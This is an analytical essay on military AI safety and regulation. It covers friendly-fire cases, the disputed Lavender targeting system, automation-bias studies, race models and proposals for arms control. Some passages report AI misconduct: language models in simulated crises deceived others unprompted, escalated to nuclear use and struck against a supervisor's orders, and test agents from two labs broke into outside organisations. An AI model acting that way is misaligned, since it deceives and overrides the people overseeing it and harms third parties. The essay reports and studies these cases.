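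Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon testing chief, objected that Patriots had no reason to be shooting at aircraft. The coalition controlled the skies, so almost any aircraft over Iraq was friendly. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, he argued that if the system couldn't tell a plane from a missile, it needed much tighter rules of engagement. A similar mistake happened in December 2024, when an American warship in the Red Sea mistook an American Super Hornet for a Houthi missile and shot it down, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both crew members ejected safely.

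Inquiries like these are good evidence of how failures happen, because investigators can compare recordings with testimony, but not of how often, because nobody opens an inquiry when a crew correctly holds fire. Governments also investigate their own forces, and the Vincennes team had neither the airliner's flight recorder nor its wreckage. The findings about people and organisations apply to AI better than the findings about software do. The British inquiry could identify criteria that were too broad, but a learned classifier has no written criteria to read and tighten.

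### Target lists in Gaza

Evidence from current wars is closer to today's technology but much harder to check. The most detailed account concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that Simmons-Edler and colleagues list among deployed military AI. Yuval Abraham's article *‘Lavender’* (2024), written for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, who described software that rated people in Gaza by how closely they resembled known militants.

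The Israeli military replied in *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database in Gaza* (The Guardian, 2024) that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". It described Lavender as a database that analysts use to cross-reference intelligence.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Israel uses AI to help produce targets | Documented: the military publicly described a system called the Gospel in November 2023 |
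| Lavender exists | Documented: the military confirms the database but disputes what it does |
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants | Disputed: the officers allege it, while the military denies that the database is a list of people approved for attack |
| About 10% of those people were marked wrongly | Alleged: the officers cite a manual check of several hundred names |
| One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly confirming that it was a man | Disputed: the military maintains that analysts must examine each target independently |
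| For each junior militant, rules allowed attackers to kill 15 or 20 civilians | Disputed: the military maintains that it assesses proportionality for each strike |

The dispute is partly about wording, because a database that cross-references intelligence can also rank people. Abraham cites a 2023 university lecture in which an Israeli intelligence officer described using machine learning to find militants who resembled known ones. The lecture makes the accusation more plausible, but it doesn't establish how the military used Lavender after October 2023. The military could settle much of the dispute by releasing records of how it approved targets, but it hasn't done so.

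If the officers' figures are right, a 10% error rate on a list of 37,000 means the software wrongly marked 3,700 people. That estimate is rough. With a manual check of 300 names, for example, sampling error would put the true rate between about 6.6% and 13.4%, or between 2,400 and 5,000 people. The estimate isn't a death toll, because being listed didn't mean being attacked. It also leaves out relatives and neighbours killed in attacks on people the software had marked correctly.

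Here, "10%" means the share of the list that was wrong. An error rate of 10% would be far worse if it meant the share of innocent people whom the software flags. Suppose the software screened 500,000 men, of whom 30,000 were militants. If it wrongly flagged 10% of the other 470,000, it would mark 47,000 innocent men, more than everyone on the reported list. To mark only 3,700 of them, a tenth of the reported list, it would have to flag fewer than 1%. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a false-alarm rate below 1% for a tool that gets one name in ten wrong. A ministry's error limit is meaningful only if it specifies the denominator.

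The reported human check would have done little to reduce these errors. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. Confirming that a target is male can reveal that a phone has passed to a woman, but not that it has passed to another man. According to Abraham's sources, the software sometimes flagged police officers, civil defence workers and people who shared a militant's name, and the check would also miss most of those mistakes.

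AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran war raises the same problem of evidence. The number of targets struck per day measures the pace of a campaign, not its accuracy. When a strike hits the wrong building, the cause could be an outdated database entry, a model that misclassified an image, an officer who approved the target too quickly, or a weapon that missed. Each would need a different remedy, and outsiders can rarely tell which one occurred without the target file and the system's logs. Until investigators have these, claims that AI caused a particular death or made the strikes more precise remain unproven.

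### Does a human check help?

Experiments can isolate the human part of the decision. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when their own judgement or other evidence should have led them to a different answer. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2024) tested both on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an adversary. Some then learned what a human analyst or an AI aid had concluded, and could change their answer. The researchers also varied how competent the analyst or aid was said to be. They assigned these conditions at random, so they could conclude that the advice caused differences in how often participants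 changed their answers.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to relying on it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and the way the aid was described also affected their choices.

If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could make over-reliance worse by giving them confidence before they know how the system fails. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey. They were in no danger, their mistakes couldn't kill anyone, and they hadn't trained with the aid for months. Military training could reduce the bias or, as with the Patriot crews, reinforce it. The experiment is good evidence that how well a human check works depends on the person doing it, but it doesn't establish the error rate that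 a safety case for a particular weapon would need. Measuring that rate would take trials with real operators, using the actual interface under time pressure, with some deliberately wrong recommendations.

### Language models in simulated crises

Other experiments replace the human players with language models acting as national leaders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an influential early study by Rivera and colleagues (2024), in which five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, chose among actions ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack while another model described the consequences. All five showed statistically significant escalation early on. Peaceful actions remained more common than escalatory ones, but most of the models occasionally chose violence or a nuclear strike, sometimes with little warning.

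Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones have produced similar results. Fujimoto and Benz report that Xu and colleagues tested 12 more recent models in 2025, including o1 and o3-mini, which work through a problem before answering. Better reasoning did not remove the risk. In the simulations, models deceived others without being told to, and some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

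In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer contest between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led fictional nuclear powers through crises over alliances, resources or the survival of a regime. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action without seeing the other's choice. The signal didn't have to match the action, so a model could bluff. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war and were described only in words, so that the models couldn't pick a number on a scale.

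| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender. Threats rarely led to de-escalation, which followed only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

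The figures for all-out war come from very few games. Gemini's 7% is one game, and GPT-5.2's 14% is two. Payne had programmed random accidents that occasionally replaced a model's action with a more extreme one, without telling the opponent that it was unintended. In both of its games, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action, which an accident then escalated to all-out war. In one, it had chosen a limited nuclear campaign against military targets, which it described as "controlled". The simulation therefore also illustrates an older danger, that a leader who escalates close to all-out war leaves no room for error.

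The most important result for testing is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons far more often when games had a deadline. It used them in one of six cases (17%) in open-ended games and in all eight cases with a deadline. These samples are tiny, but if the cases were independent, chance would produce a gap that wide less than 1% of the time. The model's win rate also rose, from none of four games to six of eight, but this is weaker evidence because chance would produce a difference at least that large about 6% of the time. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so something else in those scenarios could have contributed. Even so, a ministry that tested the model only without deadlines would have concluded that it was restrained, which is another example of the danger of distribution shift.

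A model playing a game may not behave like one advising a real headquarters. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios are artificial, and adds that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. The games had winners and losers, and some instructions described a leader as unpredictable or warned that an opportunity might not come again, so a model that escalated may have been acting out the role it was given. Training on Cold War strategy texts could also have made escalation more likely.

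There is also no simple human standard to compare the models with. Payne notes that no crisis between great powers has led to nuclear use, but that record covers only 80 years and may owe something to luck. A 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues made a more direct comparison by putting models and national security experts through the same simulated US–China crisis. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

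Given this objection, the percentages can't be read as forecasts. The finding that these models can produce escalatory plans with plausible reasons still stands, and it matters if a tired staff officer is reading those plans. A peaceful result wouldn't have shown that the models were safe, either. To learn how a model affects real advice, researchers would have to test the version a headquarters uses, with the headquarters' own instructions and data, and compare the decisions of officers with and without it.

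In 2026, AI agents also caused harm outside simulations. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both won Pentagon contracts in 2025, disclosed that models they were testing had broken into the systems of outside organisations. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that Anthropic traced its own cases to misconfigured evaluations. None of this happened in a military system, and a few disclosed incidents can't give a failure rate for one. But the companies failed to contain tests they had built themselves, so a ministry that buys such models can't take the supplier's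 assurance of containment as sufficient evidence, especially if it plans to connect them to its own networks.

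## The argument that regulation depends on sustained safety work

The accidents and experiments above are informative because somebody recorded what each system did and had something to compare it with. Several researchers conclude that rules on military AI can't work without this kind of work, and that it must continue as long as the systems are in use. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion.

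1. A rule on military AI has to name a property that a system must have, such as reliability, predictability or controllability.
2. Somebody has to define that property for a particular use and find a way to measure it.
3. Measuring it takes methods, trained staff, data and access to the system.
4. Software, enemies and battlefields keep changing, so the measuring can't stop.
5. Rules without continuing safety work are therefore empty, because nobody can say what would break them, or unenforceable, because nobody can show that a system has broken them.

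The AI Now Institute argues that turning the broad goals of international governance into concrete measures "requires the use of safety engineering techniques". Three papers develop this idea but differ on what is missing and who should supply it.

### Three versions

Khlaaf and West argue that an agreed level of acceptable risk is missing. They distinguish risk tolerance, the amount of risk a society will put up with, from a risk threshold, the level above which somebody has to act. Their model is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. Starr suggested an upper limit for nuclear plants of one death a year for every 10,000 people, which he took to be about the risk people accept in everyday life. He also suggested a design target 10,000 times lower. Engineers could test a design against figures like these.

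Khlaaf and West find that no legislature or international body has agreed on equivalent thresholds for AI, and they argue that AI developers have set their own instead. They call this "safety revisionism", meaning that developers keep the vocabulary of safety engineering but change what it refers to. A developer may use "safety" for a model's tendency to follow human intentions, while an engineer uses it for freedom from intolerable risk, including the risk from a system that does exactly what its makers intended. An official who has to formally accept a weapon's remaining risk could read the developer's "safety" in the engineering sense and approve a system that nobody has tested for the hazards of its actual use.

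Simmons-Edler and colleagues are more concerned with the lack of metrics. Campaigners for a ban want "meaningful human control" over weapons, while American policy requires "appropriate" human judgment. The researchers fault both standards because neither comes with a way to tell whether a system meets it. Directive 3000.09, for example, calls for a review after model updates but doesn't define how large an update has to be. They want benchmarks for specific tasks, stress tests under changed conditions, audits of failures and monitoring in the field to make such principles "testable and enforceable". They also want a standing international forum to revise the standards, because they expect a fixed treaty to fall behind the technology.

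Fujimoto and Benz apply the argument to agreements between adversaries. They argue that arms control reduced the danger from nuclear weapons partly because experts on both sides could check physical measurements against objective standards. Nobody has a comparable method for showing whether an advanced model would escalate a crisis. Two governments could sign an agreement in good faith and still break it, because neither could be sure that its own model would follow orders. Fujimoto and Benz therefore want AI researchers to help lead the work on arms control.

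This is in tension with Khlaaf and West, who follow Starr in holding that technical experts in a democracy should only measure the risk, and that the public and its representatives should decide how much to tolerate. The positions are compatible as long as researchers only build the tests, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues also want them to help define performance thresholds, which means helping to decide how much risk to tolerate.

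All three papers argue from examples and engineering principles. None compares rules backed by testing with rules that weren't, so the argument depends on whether its premises are true.

### A ban that needed no failure rate

The obvious counterexample to the first premise is the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), part of the CCW. It forbids the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether that is their only combat function or one of several, and forbids states to transfer them to anyone. The ban applies regardless of how reliably the laser works.

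The ban on blinding laser weapons took nine years. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, recounts that Sweden and Switzerland first proposed outlawing the use of lasers against people in 1986, when most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The ICRC, where she was a senior lawyer, then held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. One examined the technical and medical effects of battlefield lasers. Another compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. The last considered whether existing law already prohibited the weapons. The experts disagreed about that, but most favoured a new protocol.

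In January 1995 the United States was still the only country to oppose a protocol on blinding lasers outright at the preparatory talks. That spring, the Chinese company Norinco offered a portable laser for sale, and its leaflet listed injuring an enemy's eyes as a major application. An American rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away was also close to production. Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes in May, and 51 American legislators wrote to the defense secretary in July. On 1 September the Pentagon renounced lasers designed to blind and backed the negotiations. The conference adopted the protocol six weeks later.

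The first premise is false as a claim about all rules, even though the protocol does contain a measurement. It defines permanent blindness as an irreversible loss of sight that leaves a person with vision below 20/200, which roughly means having to stand 20 feet away to see what others can see from 200. But doctors already had the eye chart, and nobody has to repeat the measurement whenever a laser's software changes. The expert meetings were a one-off inquiry that helped to win governments over, and the ban didn't need them to continue in order to operate.

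The protocol's ban also depends on a weapon's purpose, so two weapons that cause the same injury could get different legal treatment because their makers described them differently. The official description of the American laser, for example, presented it as a way to detect and jam optical equipment. Armies also wanted to keep their range-finders and target designators, so the protocol exempts blinding that is incidental to the legitimate use of lasers. For those lasers, it requires "all feasible precautions", including training. An army can't work out which precautions are feasible without knowing how its lasers injure people and at what distance, so the permitted uses require safety work that the ban itself does not.

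Similar bans are possible for AI. Although they emphasize metrics, Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose prohibiting AI from making nuclear launch decisions, even with human oversight, and prohibiting AI systems that issue battlefield orders to human soldiers. An investigator could check compliance with the first ban by examining the software's connections and permissions. The second is harder to apply because an officer might forward a model's orders unread.

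The ICRC's *Working paper on critical elements for inclusion in a legally binding instrument* (2026) recommends a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly. Whether a weapon's target profile describes a person depends on its design. The paper also recommends restricting other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. If a weapon relies on a learned classifier to recognise tanks, compliance with that restriction has to be judged by measuring the classifier's performance.

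### Who decides what is safe enough

Commanders already apply the proportionality rule without a formula, so a lawyer might object to the second premise on the ground that the law of war works without measurements. But a court can ask a commander what they knew and why they fired, and it can't question a classifier in the same way. More of the judgement therefore has to come before the attack, when the commander decides whether to use the weapon at all. To make that decision, the commander needs to know how often the weapon hits the wrong thing, even if the law leaves "excessive" undefined.

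A different weakness of the second premise is that measuring a property doesn't establish how much of it is enough. Trials might show that a drone mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a troop carrier, but they can't show whether that error rate is acceptable. Khlaaf and West agree, and want legislatures, courts and civil society to set the thresholds, which they concede could take years or decades. The dependence is reversed at this step, because engineers can't say whether a system passes until society decides what is acceptable.

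Nuclear power is an imperfect model for that decision. People who live near a power plant can usually vote for the government that regulates it, but the civilians at risk from a weapon are mostly citizens of another country. Khlaaf and West ask whose safety counts, and under which body of law, but don't answer. A threshold also couldn't replace the proportionality rule, which applies to each attack. At most, it could limit how often a weapon attacks unintended targets.

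### Regulating before the methods exist

One objection to the third premise is that a government could wait forever. If regulation depends on methods that researchers haven't invented, armies already deploying AI benefit from every year of delay. Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. He was speaking about the CCW conference of November 2026, which gave experts another two years to develop an instrument, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

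A lack of methods for assessing safety is a reason to delay regulation only if armies may use a system until somebody proves it unsafe. If they must first show that it is safe, poor methods lead to less deployment instead of less regulation. The AI Now Institute's proposed moratorium follows this logic. Crude methods are also enough for some rules. A regulator who can't establish that a system fails only once in a million uses can still require about 3,000 trials without a failure, which would rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000 with 95% confidence.

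A moratorium that places the burden of proof on armies would also hold back any system that would have spared civilians. It would bind only the states that accepted it, and those with the most to lose have the least reason to accept. Fujimoto and Benz take the more modest position that talks should begin with imperfect definitions, partly because the talks could discourage states from building weapons that nobody will be able to verify. They would rely on human oversight until states agree on what to prohibit, but the Patriot and Vincennes cases show that oversight can be a weak substitute for prohibition.

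Getting access to military AI systems is harder than developing methods to test them. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge the criticism that openness can reveal weaknesses for an enemy to exploit. To avoid this, Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose that each government use its own staff to test its own systems against shared standards. That would protect secrets and might well improve the weapons, but other states would have to take the results on trust.

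### Standards that keep moving

If the fourth premise is right, a rule written for this year's model may not suit the next one. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) goes furthest in accepting this. It proposes controls on AI whose thresholds would change with benchmark results. The benchmarks would measure what systems can do in realistic conditions, whereas many existing proposals use computing power as a proxy for danger.

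If thresholds are easy to change, a ministry in a hurry could relax one between two versions of a weapon and call the change a technical update. Khlaaf and West fear this kind of erosion. To guard against capture by industry, *The LLM Mirage* recommends that evaluators be independent of the companies they assess, that they publish aggregate results and how they build their benchmarks, and that independent researchers and civil society help govern the process. Separating the test from the threshold would be a further safeguard. Engineers could revise the test whenever the enemy found a new way to fool a classifier, but any change in the tolerated error rate would need a public decision.

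### Could safer weapons do more harm?

Some opponents of autonomous weapons worry that successful safety work may lead armies to use these weapons more, because a weapon with a good test record is easier to defend in a parliament and easier to export. If engineers cut a drone's rate of wrongful attacks from one in 1,000 flights to one in 2,000, and the army responded by flying it 30,000 times a year instead of 10,000, wrongful attacks would rise from 10 to 15 a year.

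The arithmetic is right, but it is a stronger objection to limits per flight than to safety work. Starr's limit for nuclear power was a number of deaths per person per year, so building more plants would have used up more of the allowance. A ministry could similarly cap a weapon's expected wrongful attacks over a year or a campaign, and would then have to improve the drone further or fly it less. Total harm also depends on what the drone replaces, and could still fall if the extra missions take the place of shelling. How much more armies would use a safer weapon is an empirical question that the three papers don't answer.

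Neglecting safety work wouldn't prevent the sales either. The AI Now Institute notes that Israeli start-ups want to export AI weapons as "battle-tested" and more precise, although the evaluations behind such systems aren't public. A buyer with its own testers could at least check the claim. But a lower error rate wouldn't satisfy someone who believes that a machine should never select a person to kill. That belief supports a ban based on target type, which testing can't replace.

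### Rules that create the work

*Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) presents the most serious challenge to the conclusion. It argues from history that governance often begins when people perceive an extreme risk, citing nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and suggests that fear of autonomous weapons could have the same effect. The history of the laser protocol partly supports this argument. Expert reports had circulated for years, but according to Doswald-Beck, much of the remaining indifference disappeared only when the weapons were about to go on sale.

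Rules can also prompt new safety work. The Pentagon's action plan on civilian harm, for example, led to the 2023 change in its system-safety standard. Fujimoto and Benz describe how a 1987 treaty banned one Soviet missile but not another that looked the same from outside, so experts developed a radiation detector to tell them apart.

The biological weapons treaty, by contrast, still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation, which Fujimoto and Benz attribute partly to the difficulty of telling military research from civilian. Fear was enough to get the treaty adopted, but not to give members a way to check one another. A rule is therefore most likely to lead to safety work when somebody has the money, the access and a reason to do it.

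These cases show that safety work does not have to come before regulation, but certain rules may still depend on such work once they are in force.

### The strong claim and the weak one

The strong version of the argument is that no regulation is possible without prior safety work, and the weak version is that some rules need it. Whether a given rule needs it depends on what someone has to find out to apply the rule.

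| Kind of rule | Example | Before adoption | While in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban by purpose, target or role | Blinding lasers; AI that decides on nuclear launches | No performance tests, though evidence of harm can win support | Inspection of designs, connections and permissions |
| Duty to notify or consult | Telling Congress when Directive 3000.09 changes; an incident hotline | None | None to send the message, but reports of failures need monitoring |
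| Moratorium until there is evidence | The AI Now Institute's proposal | None | Little to keep it in place, a great deal to justify ending it |
| Limit on time or place | A drone that must land after 20 minutes | Ordinary engineering to show that the limit is feasible | Checks on the timer or boundary, repeated when the software changes |
| Performance standard | At most one civilian vehicle in 1,000 mistaken for a target | A workable test and an agreed threshold | New trials after updates or in new conditions, plus monitoring |
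| Ban on a bad property | No unpredictable autonomous weapons | None to agree on the words | An agreed test of predictability, applied to each system and version |

The strong claim holds only for performance standards, and even there a legislature could pass the rule first and order the tests afterwards. The weak claim covers much of what defence ministries do, because they mostly permit systems subject to conditions. Directive 3000.09 sets such conditions, as does any contract that specifies how well a model must perform.

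According to A News, the ICRC has urged states to prohibit both autonomous weapons that target humans directly and those that are unpredictable. The first ban would require a government to give up weapons with human target profiles. But without an agreed test of predictability, a government could accept the second ban, declare all its weapons predictable and keep them.

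## Why safety effort fades under competition and success

A performance standard for military AI requires repeated trials, which need continued funding. Governments become less willing to fund them when a rival might field a similar weapon first, or when a long run without accidents makes the trials look unnecessary.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how competition erodes safety. The model describes teams racing to build the first powerful AI, but it also fits other technology races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

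Each of n teams gets a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

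Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, at

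s = µ/(en),

or at total safety if that fraction is above 1.

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 1, each team chooses s = 1/2, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Neither team gains anything by cutting corners, because each has the same 50% chance of finishing first as it would if both chose total safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

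| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The danger falls when teams are less hostile to each other and when µ is higher, which makes skill matter more and corner-cutting matter less. Adding teams usually increases the danger. It is also greater when teams have information about their own or their rivals' capabilities than when they have none, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks.

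A defence ministry usually knows something about its own weapons, so total ignorance isn't a realistic alternative, and the other two columns don't consistently favour secrecy, even though that last result seems to count against the openness arms control relies on. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled a race over time in which disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capabilities exceed a steadily rising safety threshold. In their model, hiding capabilities makes it harder for two firms to keep to a safe pace. They also found that firms race perpetually when the risk of disaster is low, but not when it is high.

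In both models, a disaster hurts every competitor. When a drone hits a farm truck, most of the harm falls on the people in the truck and little on the army that launched it, so the army has less reason for caution than the teams in the models. But few military AI projects have a single prize that only the first to finish can win, so the pressure to rush is weaker. The models explain why rivals might cut safety without wanting to, but their percentages aren't estimates for any real weapon.

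### Spending safety on performance

Making safety easier to achieve may not reduce risk. Robert Trager and four co-authors modelled how competitors use a safety breakthrough. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains that they can keep the same performance and be safer, or accept the old level of risk and get more performance. Competition pushes them towards the second choice, and the extra risk they take can cancel the whole safety benefit.

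The same could happen to the drone from the earlier examples, which has a 3.9% chance of a wrongful attack per flight. If engineers halve its error rate and commanders respond by doubling the area it patrols, it passes twice as many civilian vehicles on each flight. The army has a more useful weapon, but the chance of a wrongful attack is still 3.9%, so the people below are no safer.

The breakthrough does reduce risk if competitors are already getting as much performance as they practically can, because they can't trade the added safety for more performance. Safety research therefore helps most where developers were already reckless. Total risk can also rise in this model, but only if the breakthrough works at every level of performance and the model uses a particular formula to determine who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers that combination very unlikely in practice.

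A second model produces a rise more easily. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states racing to deploy a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or deploy the most capable version it can build. Both states lose 1 if there is a disaster. The loser of the race loses e, which is less than 1.

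In one of the paper's examples, one state is ahead and enmity is 0.3. If the most capable version of the weapon carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster each time a state deploys it, both states can hold back until the laggard catches up, and then use the weaker version. Below about 17%, both deploy the most capable version at once. With the paper's other settings, and assuming that the states settle on the safest stable strategies, reducing the most capable version's risk from 22% to 16% raises the chance that the race ends in disaster from about 4% to about 17%. Even if that version's risk falls to 5%, the lowest the example allows, the overall risk is about 5%, which is still higher than when the version's risk was 22%.

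A safety improvement therefore raises total risk only if fear of an accident was holding the states back, and the improvement is big enough to remove that fear but too small to offset the added risk from what they do next. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements always help. Stafford and colleagues find that this level is lower between bitter enemies, because they need less encouragement to take the risk. However, greater enmity never lowers the overall danger.

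The same paper suggests that the competitor to watch is a state slightly behind a hated rival, which may cut corners because it can't win otherwise. A state that is far behind may give up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found a similar tendency in people. Participants responded to their opponent's previous choice and to their own position, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. An idealised game can't establish how a defence ministry would behave, but it suggests that the effect doesn't depend on players who calculate perfectly.

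A regulator can limit how far safety improvements are traded for performance by capping performance as well. If a drone's approval specifies its operating area and flight time, a better classifier doesn't automatically entitle the army to extend either.

### Believing in an arms race

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, doubts that there is an AI arms race. He uses Michael Wallace's definition, under which rivals are in an arms race when competition makes their military spending grow abnormally fast. Normal growth is 4% to 5% a year, and growth in an arms race exceeds 10%. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of its budget.

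That figure is six years old, but the test is hard for AI to meet at any plausible level of spending. A tenfold increase in AI spending over five years would have added only a little over 1% a year to the 2020 budget. Scharre also points out that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and that most private investment in it is unrelated to weapons.

He still thinks the competition is dangerous. States face a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less secure. If officials believe that a rival is about to field an AI weapon, they may skip tests to field their own first, and the rival may then do the same. This can happen even when both sides spend modestly, so it can't be detected by using military budgets to identify arms races.

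His best evidence that deadlines shorten testing is the V-22 Osprey, which had no foreign competitor. The aircraft takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Under schedule pressure, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of vortex ring state, in which a descending rotor loses lift in its own disturbed air. In April 2000, vortex ring state caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than completing the tests. A slow bureaucracy does not prevent rushing either. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to reach its first operational deployment, but it went into production before its first test flight.

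Talk of a race can also change what officials accept as safe. Khlaaf and West argue that AI developers use a supposed race with China to justify lower safety thresholds. By contrast, they note, Chauncey Starr proposed strict limits for nuclear power during an actual nuclear arms race. His example undermines the claim that competition makes strict limits impossible, but since a power station isn't a weapon, it doesn't prove that such limits have no disadvantages in a race.

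### Commanders want weapons that work

The opposing view is that armies don't need regulators to make them care about reliability, because a commander whose drones attack decoys or their own side's carriers is losing the battle. Scharre acknowledges strong institutional pressure for robust equipment. Armies often accept equipment that is bigger, heavier or harder to use than its civilian equivalent because it can survive rougher conditions.

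This is a real incentive, and it probably works best against failures that a unit notices, such as a drone that crashes or misses. It is weaker for failures that hurt people outside the unit. If a drone destroys a farm truck and its operators record it as a troop carrier, the army may never learn of the mistake. Armed forces also tolerate more accidents than most employers. Accidents outside combat killed over 5,000 American service members between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the force.

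Delay can also kill people, and a 2026 American memo counts it as a risk in its own right. Suppose a new system for shooting down drones would save five soldiers a month, and thorough trials would take six months. If the ministry waits for the trials, 30 soldiers die whom the system would have saved. If there is a 20% chance that the untested version has a fault that would kill 100 people before anyone found it, fielding it now would cause 20 deaths on average, so waiting is the worse choice. At a 40% chance, the average rises to 40 deaths, and the ministry should wait.

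The argument for speed therefore depends on how likely a serious fault is, which a ministry can't estimate without some testing. But it could field the system first where no civilian aircraft fly, so that soldiers there benefit while the trials continue.

### Why a clean record is misleading

Safety effort can also fade without a rival. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. Their parts interact in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't follow, which he called interactive complexity. They are also tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. Adding safeguards may not help, because each is another part that can interact with the rest. Perrow recommended abandoning the worst of these systems.

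Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which ran dangerous systems with remarkably few accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations. Staff trained constantly, reported small errors, and let the person who knew most make urgent decisions, whatever their rank. On a carrier's deck, even a junior sailor could halt flight operations.

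The two theories are hard to test against each other because a long clean record could mean that an organisation is well run or that its accident hasn't happened yet. The theories also suggest different remedies. On the Vincennes, the captain merely acknowledged the officer who thought the aircraft might be a commercial flight. The Berkeley group's findings would favour training crews to stop and check when somebody dissents, while Perrow's theory would favour giving them more time or a weapon that is harder to launch by a single mistake. Perrow's concern matters more for an autonomous weapon that nobody can recall, because good teamwork can only help before launch.

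Even a well-run organisation can draw the wrong conclusion from success. Suppose a unit starts skipping a check, which raises the chance of a fatal error from one in 1,000 flights to one in 200. It still has a 78% chance of completing 50 flights without one, compared with 95% if it keeps the check. If someone initially thought it equally likely that the check was useless or had this effect, 50 uneventful flights should lower their estimate that it matters only from 50% to 45%. But the unit is more likely to decide that the check was a waste of time. It then treats the shorter procedure as normal and looks for the next thing to cut. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, called this the normalisation of deviance.

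### The submarine programme that kept checking

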